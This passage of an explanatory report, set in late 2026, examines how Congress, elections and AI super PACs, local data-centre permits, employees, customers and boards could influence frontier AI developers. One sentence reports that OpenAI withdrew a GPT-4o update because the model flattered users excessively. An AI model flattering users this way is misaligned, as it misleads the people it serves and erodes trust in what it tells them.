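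Bills that the outgoing Congress leaves unfinished lapse in January, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Most legislation also needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Trump has threatened to veto any AI bill he disagrees with, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. A new federal power to stop a model would therefore require either his agreement or many Republican votes. Until Congress creates one, the European Commission holds the strongest statutory power over a frontier model's release, and most of the companies subject to that power are American.

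## Elections and campaign money

In November 2026 American voters replaced much of Congress, which would have to write any federal AI law. An election can change a development decision only after several steps. Voters have to be concerned enough about AI for it to affect their vote. Candidates have to offer different positions on it, or change position for fear of losing. The winners then have to pass a law, and the law has to affect what frontier developers train and release. Campaign donors can intervene partway through this process by helping to decide who wins a nomination or by scaring a candidate away from a position.

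### Public concern and its rank among priorities

In NBC News' exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI will harm society more than it will help, NDTV Profit reports. In the same poll, 56% of voters called data centres "crucial" (23%) or a "major" factor (33%) in their vote for Congress, Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

The 56% figure concerns data centres, where developers train and run their models, so it is weak evidence of what voters think about the models. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey in which 1,000 American adults explained opposition to data centres in their own words. About 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry.

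Voters could also call any number of issues crucial or major, and 56% is middling compared with the figures for some other issues. In its own exit poll, CBS News (2026) found that about nine in ten voters considered government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living.

AI ranks far lower in polls that allow only one answer. In October, 3% of voters told NBC News that AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). When the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked people after the election what had driven their vote, AI came last among the options, at 1%, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Results also depend on which options a poll lists. In CNN's exit poll, 39% of voters chose the economy as their top concern, 32%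 democracy and 14% immigration, followed by health care, foreign policy and crime, according to The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters — but Democrats aren't popular either* (2026). These six shares add up to 100%, so AI was apparently not an option.

The same voter can count toward both the high and low figures. Someone who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill may call data centres crucial when asked about them, and still name the economy as the top issue. Reason argues that this happened often, since voters worry about data centres mainly because of electricity prices. If so, developers could calm much of the anger by paying for their own power, without changing their models.

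AI became more important to voters over the year. In January 2026 Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked it 29th of 39 issues, but it had risen in importance more than any other. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 49% of adults were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, close to the 54% who were very concerned about electricity prices.

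Changes in poll wording make some trends hard to read. Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?* reported that half of voters in November 2025 called AI a good thing in day-to-day life. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reported that only 33% in April 2026 said it helps people's daily lives. Opinion may have soured, but the questions also differed. The first poll asked whether AI was good or bad, while in the second 28% of voters said it made no difference.

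How highly voters rank an issue matters because legislators respond to what might lose them their seats. *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (Punchbowl News, 2026) found that in April only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues, against 93% for the cost of living. A legislator with such advisers has little to fear from doing nothing about AI. Yet action would probably be popular. When Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, respondents placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

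### How candidates responded

Voters could learn little about a candidate's position on AI from party labels. In July, Daniller and colleagues found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party's AI policies. The parties differed more clearly on data centres for a while, as President Trump praised them and many Democrats campaigned against them, but some Republicans then changed sides. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the pause was "in name only", and she won the election.

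When both candidates oppose data centres, the result of their race reveals little about the issue. Reason cites advertising data in which Democrats who featured data centres tended to do worse than those who did not, and suggests this was because Republicans had already adopted the same position. Another possible explanation is that candidates in difficult districts were more willing to try the message. If candidates did converge, voters influenced them before the vote, though mostly on where companies may build and who pays for the electricity.

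In Florida, a super PAC opposed to state AI laws spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Donalds won, and he publicly supported state AI regulation anyway.

### Leading the Future and Public First

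The committee that backed Donalds belongs to Leading the Future, a network launched in August 2025 that wants light national regulation of AI in place of state laws. Its named donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Money goes to Democrats through an affiliate called Think Big and to Republicans through one called American Mission. A nonprofit arm, Build American AI, can pay for issue advertisements without disclosing its donors.

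Public First, its rival, supports transparency rules for frontier developers and export controls on advanced chips, and opposes federal preemption of state laws. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded it. Anthropic is its largest known donor. Scripps News (2026), which reviewed Federal Election Commission (FEC) records, reports that the network's main organisation had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million personally.

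The American news site The Intercept reported that Anthropic gave its money on the condition that none of it went to elections, according to a newsletter's summary of the site's analysis of FEC records (HR NEWS, 2026). Such a condition has limited effect, because a group that can use restricted money for its other work has more unrestricted money left for campaigns.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
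|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $125 million in the second half of 2025, by its own account | $80 million, according to Scripps News |
| Total spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own account |
| Spending on congressional primaries | $27.4 million | About $23 million (calculated from the networks' joint total) |
| Spending on general elections by 26 October | $7.4 million | $1.1 million |
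| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Published figures for the two networks differ partly because they count different things. Leading the Future announced about $100 million in backing at its launch and later $140 million in commitments, but donors can withdraw commitments before paying, as Brockman did with a planned second gift of $25 million. The $125 million figure covers the whole network, whereas the main committee's FEC filing covers only the $50.3 million it raised directly.

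The spending totals are harder to reconcile. The Intercept counted $50.7 million spent by both networks in the primaries, where parties choose their candidates. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, puts Leading the Future's share at $27.38 million, which leaves about $23 million for Public First. Adding general-election spending up to 26 October brings the two networks' direct spending to about $59 million, roughly half of the $117 million in the overall totals. State races, issue advertising, staff costs and spending in the last days probably account for much of the rest. The gap is larger for Public First, whose total is its own count.

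Both networks therefore draw on AI industry money, and donors on both sides have a commercial interest in the rules. National rules that replace state laws would save OpenAI and the companies in Andreessen and Horowitz's portfolio the cost of meeting several sets of requirements. Stricter rules could help Anthropic if it already meets them and its rivals do not. The donors may also believe what they say, and we cannot tell from a contribution which motive matters more.

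The win rates, 85% for Leading the Future and 59% for Public First, are poor measures of what the money achieved. Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, including some with little record on AI. Most of them would have won without its help. A donor may still find such support worthwhile, since it can bring access to someone who will almost certainly sit in Congress.

### Alex Bores and the Manhattan primary

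Spending can matter more in a primary, because voters can't use party labels to choose among the candidates. The largest contest between the two networks was the Democratic primary to succeed Representative Jerry Nadler, who was retiring from New York's 12th district, a Democratic stronghold in Manhattan. One candidate was Alex Bores, a member of the state Assembly who had written New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future named him as its first target.

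Its affiliate Think Big spent about $8.2 million against Bores, and Public First's network spent about $13.2 million for him. Apart from rounding, these figures match The Intercept's total of $21.3 million for both sides. NDTV Profit gives $15 million for Public First, which may include spending outside the FEC's count. Bores's strongest opponent, his Assembly colleague Micah Lasher, had the support of Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg. A super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent another $10 million for Lasher.

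Bores lost on 23 June. With 85% of the vote counted, Lasher had 39.1%, Bores 35% and Jack Schlossberg 11%. No one can know for certain how the $8.2 million of attacks affected the result. The margin of about four points was small enough that they could have decided the race, but so could Lasher's endorsements or Bloomberg's money. Many observers even thought the attacks had helped Bores by letting him run as an opponent of the AI industry.

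The money may also have been meant as a warning to other legislators. Bores said in his concession speech that powerful people had "decided they wanted to make me an example". A state legislator considering an AI bill now knows that it could bring $8 million in attacks, but might also expect $13 million in support, which weakens the threat. However, Anthropic is Public First's largest known donor, even if its gift was not meant for elections. A legislator who wants to regulate frontier developers may therefore have to rely on a group that one of them helps to fund.

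Its win in the primary also hurt Leading the Future. Brockman backed out of his planned gift amid strong objections from OpenAI's employees. Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. Bores's law remained in place after he lost.

### The South Carolina Senate race and the claim that voters beat AI money

In South Carolina, the network's allies spent heavily on the losing side. Republican Senator Darline Graham was defending a seat in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future, joined the race in its final weeks as the seat came to look vulnerable. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the spending at $4.8 million through two campaign arms. UA.News gives the same total but divides it between Building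 the Future and American Mission. NDTV Profit's figure of "more than $4.1 million" may leave out part of this spending or stop at an earlier date.

Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, whose technology programme included phone-free schools and more protection for children online. Carson of Public First said the defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you". Bores likewise called an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry "kryptonite for a campaign".

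Such conclusions are doubtful because the two races were different. In Manhattan, Democratic voters were choosing among several Democrats, and Leading the Future singled out one for his record on AI. In South Carolina, its allies tried to protect Graham, a Republican, from a national swing against her party. She could have lost even if most voters had no opinion about her donors.

That swing had obvious causes outside AI. CBS News' *Exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) describes the election as a referendum on Trump, whose approval stood at 38%. In an Associated Press survey of about 80,000 voters, about four in ten said they wanted to express opposition to him, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Boak, Yoo and Lodhi's *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reports that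 in the same survey about two-thirds of voters said his policies had made the economy worse, and about eight in ten of those backed the Democratic candidate. This last group alone was slightly more than half of all voters.

Public First's record also suggests that party mattered more than AI policy. Several Republicans lost despite support from the network, which wanted more regulation. The Democrats it supported did better. Two of them, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, helped write state AI laws and will now enter the House.

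The national swing to the Democrats does not, however, explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic representative from California. He lost after Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes the AI industry's political groups, campaigned against him, though he may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI.

AI money was also largely absent from the close races in November. By late October the two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections, according to The Intercept's analysis. The Intercept attributes this retreat to the industry learning how people felt about data centres and AI. If that is right, public opinion weakened the donors before the vote, but the results would not show it because so little of the money was spent on those races. Leading the Future said instead that primaries were a better place to make candidates known and shape their approach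 to AI.

Much larger sums from the technology industry went to losing candidates. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI develops frontier models, spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, and Democrats won nearly every statewide race there. But Musk was backing a party, so his spending is a poor test of whether voters reject candidates for their views on AI.

The August survey in Talking Points Memo is better evidence that the issue influenced voters. Among people who opposed data centres, 48% intended to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. The association between opposing data centres and favouring Democrats remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. The causation might still run the other way, since people who already disliked Trump could have turned against data centres because he praised them. CBS News' *Data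 centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans also opposed a new data centre in their area, yet mostly voted for Republican candidates.

To separate these effects, researchers would have to compare candidates who differed on AI but in little else. They could predict each Republican's result from the district's earlier votes, the candidate's incumbency and the national swing, and check whether Republicans with AI money did worse than predicted. The estimate would be rough because there were few such races and donors sometimes enter a race when their candidate is already in trouble, as in South Carolina. Researchers could also interview the same people before and after the campaign to see whether those who turned against AI later changed their vote. Or they could run an experiment that shows voters invented candidates whose AI policies and donors vary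 at random. This would isolate the effect of each, but it wouldn't show how much each matters in a real campaign, where voters also consider issues such as inflation and a war.

### From winning seats to passing laws

The winners may not use their offices to influence frontier development. Hinojosa, who will govern Texas, promised a moratorium on data centres, and much of Andrews's programme for the Senate concerned children. Representative Valerie Foushee, who had more than $1.6 million in support from Public First in her primary, has made more relevant promises, to regulate chatbots and to demand federal transparency and technical standards for generative AI. Whether those standards would change a development decision depends on what they require and who can enforce them.

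Members of Congress also may not vote as their donors hope. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among the candidates helped most by Leading the Future's spending, calls for "federal guardrails". Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects members to fear angry voters more than pro-AI spending. Roll-call votes in 2027 will test that prediction better than election-week statements.

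Even a determined majority faces a possible veto, and it also faces the Senate's 60-vote threshold, as Leading the Future's spokesman Jesse Hunt pointed out after the election. The threshold favours whoever wants to block a bill, so a network can gain a great deal from a fairly small number of friendly senators. It also hinders Leading the Future's main aim, a federal law that overrides state AI laws, which would usually need 60 votes too. If neither side gets 60 votes, the state laws stay in force and Congress creates no new power to stop a model. Leading the Future says it will keep spending in the 2028 campaign, and Guardrails Alliance says it will oppose the candidates whom the industry backs.

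## Local permits, employees and customers as sources of pressure

A frontier developer needs sites, electricity, skilled staff and paying users. Anyone who can withhold one of these can bargain with the company without waiting for an election or a new AI law. Their leverage depends on how easily the developer can find a substitute. A county that refuses a data centre has little leverage if the company can build in the next county, and the same is true of a researcher who threatens to resign but can be quickly replaced.

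### The approvals a data centre needs

Developers train and run frontier models in data centres, which they often rent. OpenAI, for example, uses a campus in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle operates. Local pressure therefore often reaches developers through another company, which applies for the permits.

| Approval | Who usually decides | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | City or county, sometimes its voters directly | Stops the project on that site |
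| Grid connection | Electric utility and grid operator, under a state utility commission | Leaves the project to wait or generate its own power |
| Water supply | Local water supplier or state agency | Forces a change of water source or cooling system |
| Air and stormwater permits | State environmental agency | Stops on-site power plants or construction |
| Tax relief | State legislature, city or county | Makes the project more expensive |

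Voters choose some of these officials. In Georgia they elect the commission that regulates the state's electric utility, and in November 2025 two Democrats won seats on it. One of them, Peter Hubbard, told WIRED that affordability was his voters' main concern and data centres "a very close second" (*New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers*, 2025).

### Cancelled projects, moratoria and ballot measures

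Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March 2026. The tracker, run by the AI security company 10a Labs, counted 17 such projects, worth $98 billion, in the second quarter of 2025. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts only cancellations, which totaled at least $260 billion by early October, about half of it in the third quarter. By its count, roughly half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were canceled.

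*Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a third tracker, Relae, found that 16 projects stopped in the third quarter. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the halted investment for that quarter at $64 billion, about half of Heatmap's figure. The trackers may differ in which projects they find and how they value them. Heatmap thinks its own total is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. Johnson's total of $271 million since 2024 must be a misprint, probably for $271 billion.

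These figures do not show how much investment local opposition prevented. A delayed project may still go ahead, although Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion* (2026) describes all 75 projects in its headline as "successfully blocked". A project may also have stopped for reasons other than opposition. The consultancy Exponent (2025) examined an early Data Center Watch report and noted that permitting or regulatory changes had caused many of the delays. Several large projects on the list had met no local opposition, and the company had simply proposed something similar nearby. Equipment and power are also in short supply. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites a February estimate that up to half of the projects due in 2026 could be late, with community opposition as one of several causes.

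Some governments have temporarily stopped approving projects. Early in 2026, legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoria, and Maine came within one House vote of adopting the first. Texas and New York later introduced pauses. In September the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, voted to pause new applications, according to a headline carried with DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

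Voters could also decide on data centres directly. In April 2026 Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed only five local measures for the year. On 3 November alone, communities in ten states voted on 41, and 40 of the results favoured limits, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) gives a slightly higher count of 44 restrictive measures, 21 of them in Ohio. In both counts, the only result that did not favour limits was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a rule requiring public hearings on large industrial projects.

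Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of the measures began with citizens rather than officials, and that 77% of voters sided against data centres. It also cites a claim by Data Center Resistance that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. That ratio comes from one side of the dispute, but if it is roughly right, money had far less effect in these votes than it may have had in congressional primaries.

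The measures were mostly milder than the coverage suggested. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) states in its headline that all ten states voted to ban data centres, but its text identifies at least six localities that specifically voted for a ban. In the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard, 76% and 77% of voters supported a ban, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Many other communities capped a site's electrical demand (typically at 25 megawatts), paused approvals for a period such as 180 days, or required voters' consent for large projects. One Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it.

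In many cases state law protects projects that already have their approvals, so the new limits mainly affect later ones.

### Texas's pause on grid approvals

On 3 August 2026 Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking to connect to the state's main grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) states that no project may move forward until the audit is complete, and that ERCOT will refuse to connect any that fails to comply. ERCOT then had connection requests totalling about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand in its history, with roughly 90% from data centres.

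The audit required ERCOT to verify the claims of large users in "Batch Zero", the first group it would study under new connection rules, according to Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update*. Large users were those expecting to draw at least 75 megawatts. ERCOT also had to collect information on electricity, water, public subsidies, effects on neighbours and ownership from every data centre or cryptocurrency mine of at least 25 megawatts that was not yet drawing power. It paused its connection studies during the audit. About 300 of the 1,800 projects waiting for a connection were in Batch Zero, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*.

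The pause had three large exceptions, Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) reports. It did not apply to data centres under construction that already had approval to connect, to those that generate their own power and need no connection, or to those in parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid. These exceptions explain why descriptions of the order differed so much. Seyfarth, a law firm, notes that the governor's office called it a pause on all pending connection requests. Gibson Dunn, another law firm, concluded in *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) that it was "not a moratorium on data center development".

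The regulators also had limited authority. On 19 August they conceded to a Texas House committee that they had no explicit power over effects on communities and would rely on developers' voluntary statements, according to Holland & Knight's *Data Center Industry Responds In Wake Of Texas' Dynamic Regulatory Changes* (2026). Companies still had reason to cooperate, because ERCOT could remove them from Batch Zero if they didn't respond. By early December, 95% of projects had answered.

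On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop approving permits for data centres until ERCOT had finished its review. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that in October two advocacy groups noticed the agency was still clearing some construction permits, and that the agency then suspended those too. The agency resumed normal reviews in mid-November, about two weeks after Abbott lost the election and more than three weeks before ERCOT's report was due. According to Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze*, the first permit after that apparently went to a $24 billion data centre planned by SpaceX, whose AI business is a frontier developer.

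The public has learned little from the audit so far. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that ERCOT asked more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers, and that by 3 December only six had indicated that they might agree. ERCOT will publish combined figures but will not list the projects that refused. The moratorium that Gina Hinojosa promised could begin when she takes office on 19 January, and she wants it to last until legislators pass stricter rules. If her moratorium has the same exceptions, it will affect the same limited set of projects.

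### What a refused site changes

A single refusal probably changes only where a developer builds. Developers can train a model far from its users, so they can choose among many states and some foreign countries. Companies also seem to prepare for refusals by filing several requests for the same project. Texas now requires applicants to disclose whether they have made duplicate requests elsewhere in the state, and utility commission chair Thomas Gleeson has said that much of the demand in ERCOT's queue will never arrive. If an applicant withdraws a duplicate request, a tracker may record a cancellation even though the developer has lost no capacity.

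Construction for the largest developers continued during the Texas pause. By September Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings in Abilene, with an estimated capacity of 618 megawatts. Kern cites an estimate that the last two came online around 1 November. Developers can also avoid the grid. The head of NextEra Energy, a large American utility, expects more of the market to choose independent power where a grid connection takes five to seven years, according to S&P Global.

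Many refusals together could have a larger effect. If developers run short of sites and power, they must train smaller models, train them later, or take computing power away from customers. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports an August survey in which 75% of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home, so developers may find it harder to move to a more welcoming county. The $260 billion for the cancelled projects would have been spent over several years, so opposition did not necessarily cut a third of the more than $800 billion that the biggest technology companies expected to spend in 2026.

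The trackers count sites and dollars, not training runs. To find out whether local opposition has slowed frontier development, researchers would need to compare the computing power each developer planned with what it obtained, and separate the effect of refused permits from that of shortages of chips and grid equipment. Developers publish too little about their plans for outsiders to do this well.

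Even a severe shortage of sites would mainly affect the scale and pace of training. A zoning board can ask about noise, water and traffic, but it usually has no legal basis for asking how a developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities. Residents with leverage tend to use it to win lower bills or better protection for their water. Scarcity may also strengthen the largest companies. National Law Review reports early market commentary that existing data centres are becoming more valuable because limits on new construction protect them from competition. Many of these belong to the hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), the largest owners of data centres.

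### Employees and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Employees can object to the development decision itself. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies building frontier models published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) gives 1,324 signatories by early August, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence. Dario Amodei also signed.

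The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not ask any company to pause. CNN's headline, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), blurs this distinction. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) more accurately describes a request for help building the means to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary".

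OpenAI's response to the letter was friendly but committed it to very little. In the text Zvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company said that the world might at some point need to pace AI development and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work on the necessary tools. It gave no date or threshold for slowing its own work. Anthropic's chief executive signed the letter, so staff there were hardly using it to put pressure on him. The signatories and their employers were largely asking the US government for the same thing.

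The letter does not appear to have caused OpenAI's training pause that summer. The company had shut down a training service eight days before the letter, and Sam Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the pause, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. The letter may have made later promises easier, such as both companies' September decision to admit outside evaluators, but neither company has said that the letter changed a particular training run or release.

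In an earlier letter, from February 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI made a more specific demand. They called for limits on the military use of AI after the government had pressed Anthropic to drop its own. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that they accused officials of "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in". OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of that month. Signing a letter does not hurt an employer unless the employees who sign are prepared to do something more.

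Staff have succeeded when they could credibly threaten to leave. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, whom it had just dismissed, and he returned within days. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. About a dozen resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Neither dispute was about training a frontier model, but both show how much a company may concede to keep its staff. In 2025 Google reversed its concession by dropping its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

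Several things weaken employees' threat to quit. They may lose valuable shares if they leave early, and their new employer may be a rival doing the same work. Many also joined because they wanted to build frontier models, and think it safer to be involved than to leave the work to others. Their leverage could shrink further as AI systems take over more of the research.

### Resignations and whistleblower protection

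A resignation can inform the public even when it doesn't change the company's plans. Jan Leike, who with Sutskever had led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had lost out to new products. OpenAI dissolved their team and continued to release models. Critics who resign in protest also lose access to information about later decisions and can no longer take part in the company's internal debates.

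Journalists had revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements could cost former employees their vested shares if they criticised the company, and OpenAI did withdraw those terms that month, within about a week of the reports. The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for broader protection in June. They wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns outside their companies. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was legal.

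California's SB 53 partly addresses that problem. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. It also protects reports that the developer has violated SB 53, and contracts can't remove these rights. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

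A large developer must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. It must update the person who made the report every month and inform its officers and directors at least every quarter. A warning could affect a development decision if it reaches directors before a release, but the procedure doesn't require them to act on it.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a danger while doing other work may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law partly fills this gap. It protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the authorities, and breaking a published safety framework is now a legal violation. SB 53 protects reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company,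 but not reports to journalists.

The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can also protect people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report or the public is in imminent danger. In this respect it is broader than SB 53, but unlike SB 53, it requires a suspected breach of law.

### Customers, boycotts and protests

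Customer objections have led a developer to reverse at least one decision about which models it offers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some of whom had become attached to the model's manner, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. This case passes the counterfactual test unusually well because OpenAI had already carried out its decision. The reversal lasted until February 2026, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

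The episode also shows why customer pressure should not be treated as a safeguard. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model flatter users excessively. Customers wanted GPT-4o back because they liked using it, which is not evidence that it was safe.

Boycotts have so far targeted how developers sell their models more than how they train them. After OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their subscriptions, and Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart. Altman admitted that OpenAI had handled the announcement badly, and the company kept the contract but amended it to add limits on domestic surveillance. Employees and civil liberties groups were criticizing OpenAI at the same time, so the boycott alone can't explain the company's response.

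A boycott that moves customers from one frontier developer to another may change the companies' relative size without slowing either, but it can reward a company for a particular safeguard. This happened to some extent with Anthropic, which lost the federal government as a customer because it kept its limits on military use, and gained customers among members of the public who approved of those limits.

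Large buyers can put conditions in their contracts. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". Such a condition could affect training, since a developer might have to change how a model answers, but a developer can also comply by supplying a separate version or giving the model different instructions. Companies rarely explain why they adjusted a model's behaviour, which makes a buyer's influence hard to trace. Public buyers could also require safety tests or independent audits, though a developer with many other customers can decline the contract.

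Protesters who are neither staff nor major customers have had the least success. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. Trazzi wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to commit to halting frontier development if the other major developers agreed to halt too. Both men ended their strikes without a commitment from the companies, which lost nothing by waiting. The strikes did draw press coverage, which may help build support for a law.

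The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 shows what workers can win when an industry depends on them. After 148 days, the studios agreed not to credit AI as a writer, not to require writers to use it, and to tell writers when material they were given was AI-generated. But the writers were bargaining with companies that use AI, and the contract placed no duty on the companies that develop it. The contract also didn't settle whether scripts could be used to train models, though the union reserved its right to argue that such training was unlawful.

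### How the three compare on information, channel, leverage and time

| | Information | Channel | Leverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local authorities and voters | Details of the site, often incomplete; almost nothing about the models | Permits and ballot measures, binding for the site | Strong where sites and power are scarce, weak where the developer can move | Usually before construction, long before a particular training run |
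| Employees | Often advance knowledge of training and releases, though companies restrict access | Internal objections, open letters and protected reports; no vote | Strong if many key staff might leave, weak for one person | Often enough to act before a release |
| Customers | Mostly what the developer publishes at release | Cancelling, switching or setting contract terms | Depends on their share of revenue and on rivals' offers | Mostly after release |

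Of the three groups, only local authorities have a formally binding channel, but they know the least about the models, and employees know the most. SB 53 connects employees' knowledge to legal authority at the state level, since an employee can warn the attorney general, who can sue a developer for breaking its own safety framework. Local government has no similar connection. An employee who told a county board that the next model was dangerous would give its members a reason to worry, but seldom a lawful ground for refusing a permit.

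## Ownership, boards and courts

A board of directors can overrule or dismiss a company's chief executive, and the directors depend for their seats on whoever elects them. At most listed companies, shareholders elect the directors, with one vote per share. The five developers below are exceptions, because in each a few people hold most of the shareholder votes or the right to choose most of the board.

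| Developer | Legal form | Who elects the board | Largest voting holder | Body with a public-interest duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a charity | The OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation, which alone elects directors; it owned about 26% of the company in October 2025 | The Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation, listed in November 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; the founders can normally decide the rest | The founders' company, Founder LLC, with 50.1% | The Trust |
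| Alphabet (Google) | Ordinary corporation | Shareholders | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together just over half | None |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg, about 61% in 2025 | None |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI, now SpaceXAI) | Ordinary corporation, listed in June 2026 | Shareholders | Elon Musk, about 79% in filings from before the listing | None; xAI gave up its public benefit status in 2024 |

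Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta and is its controlling shareholder, and Elon Musk holds the same position at SpaceX. Directors who tried to dismiss either man would risk losing their own seats. At Alphabet, the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, can overrule the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, if they vote together.

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The directors decide how to weigh these interests, so the outcome depends heavily on who selects them.

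### Dual-class shares and shareholder proposals

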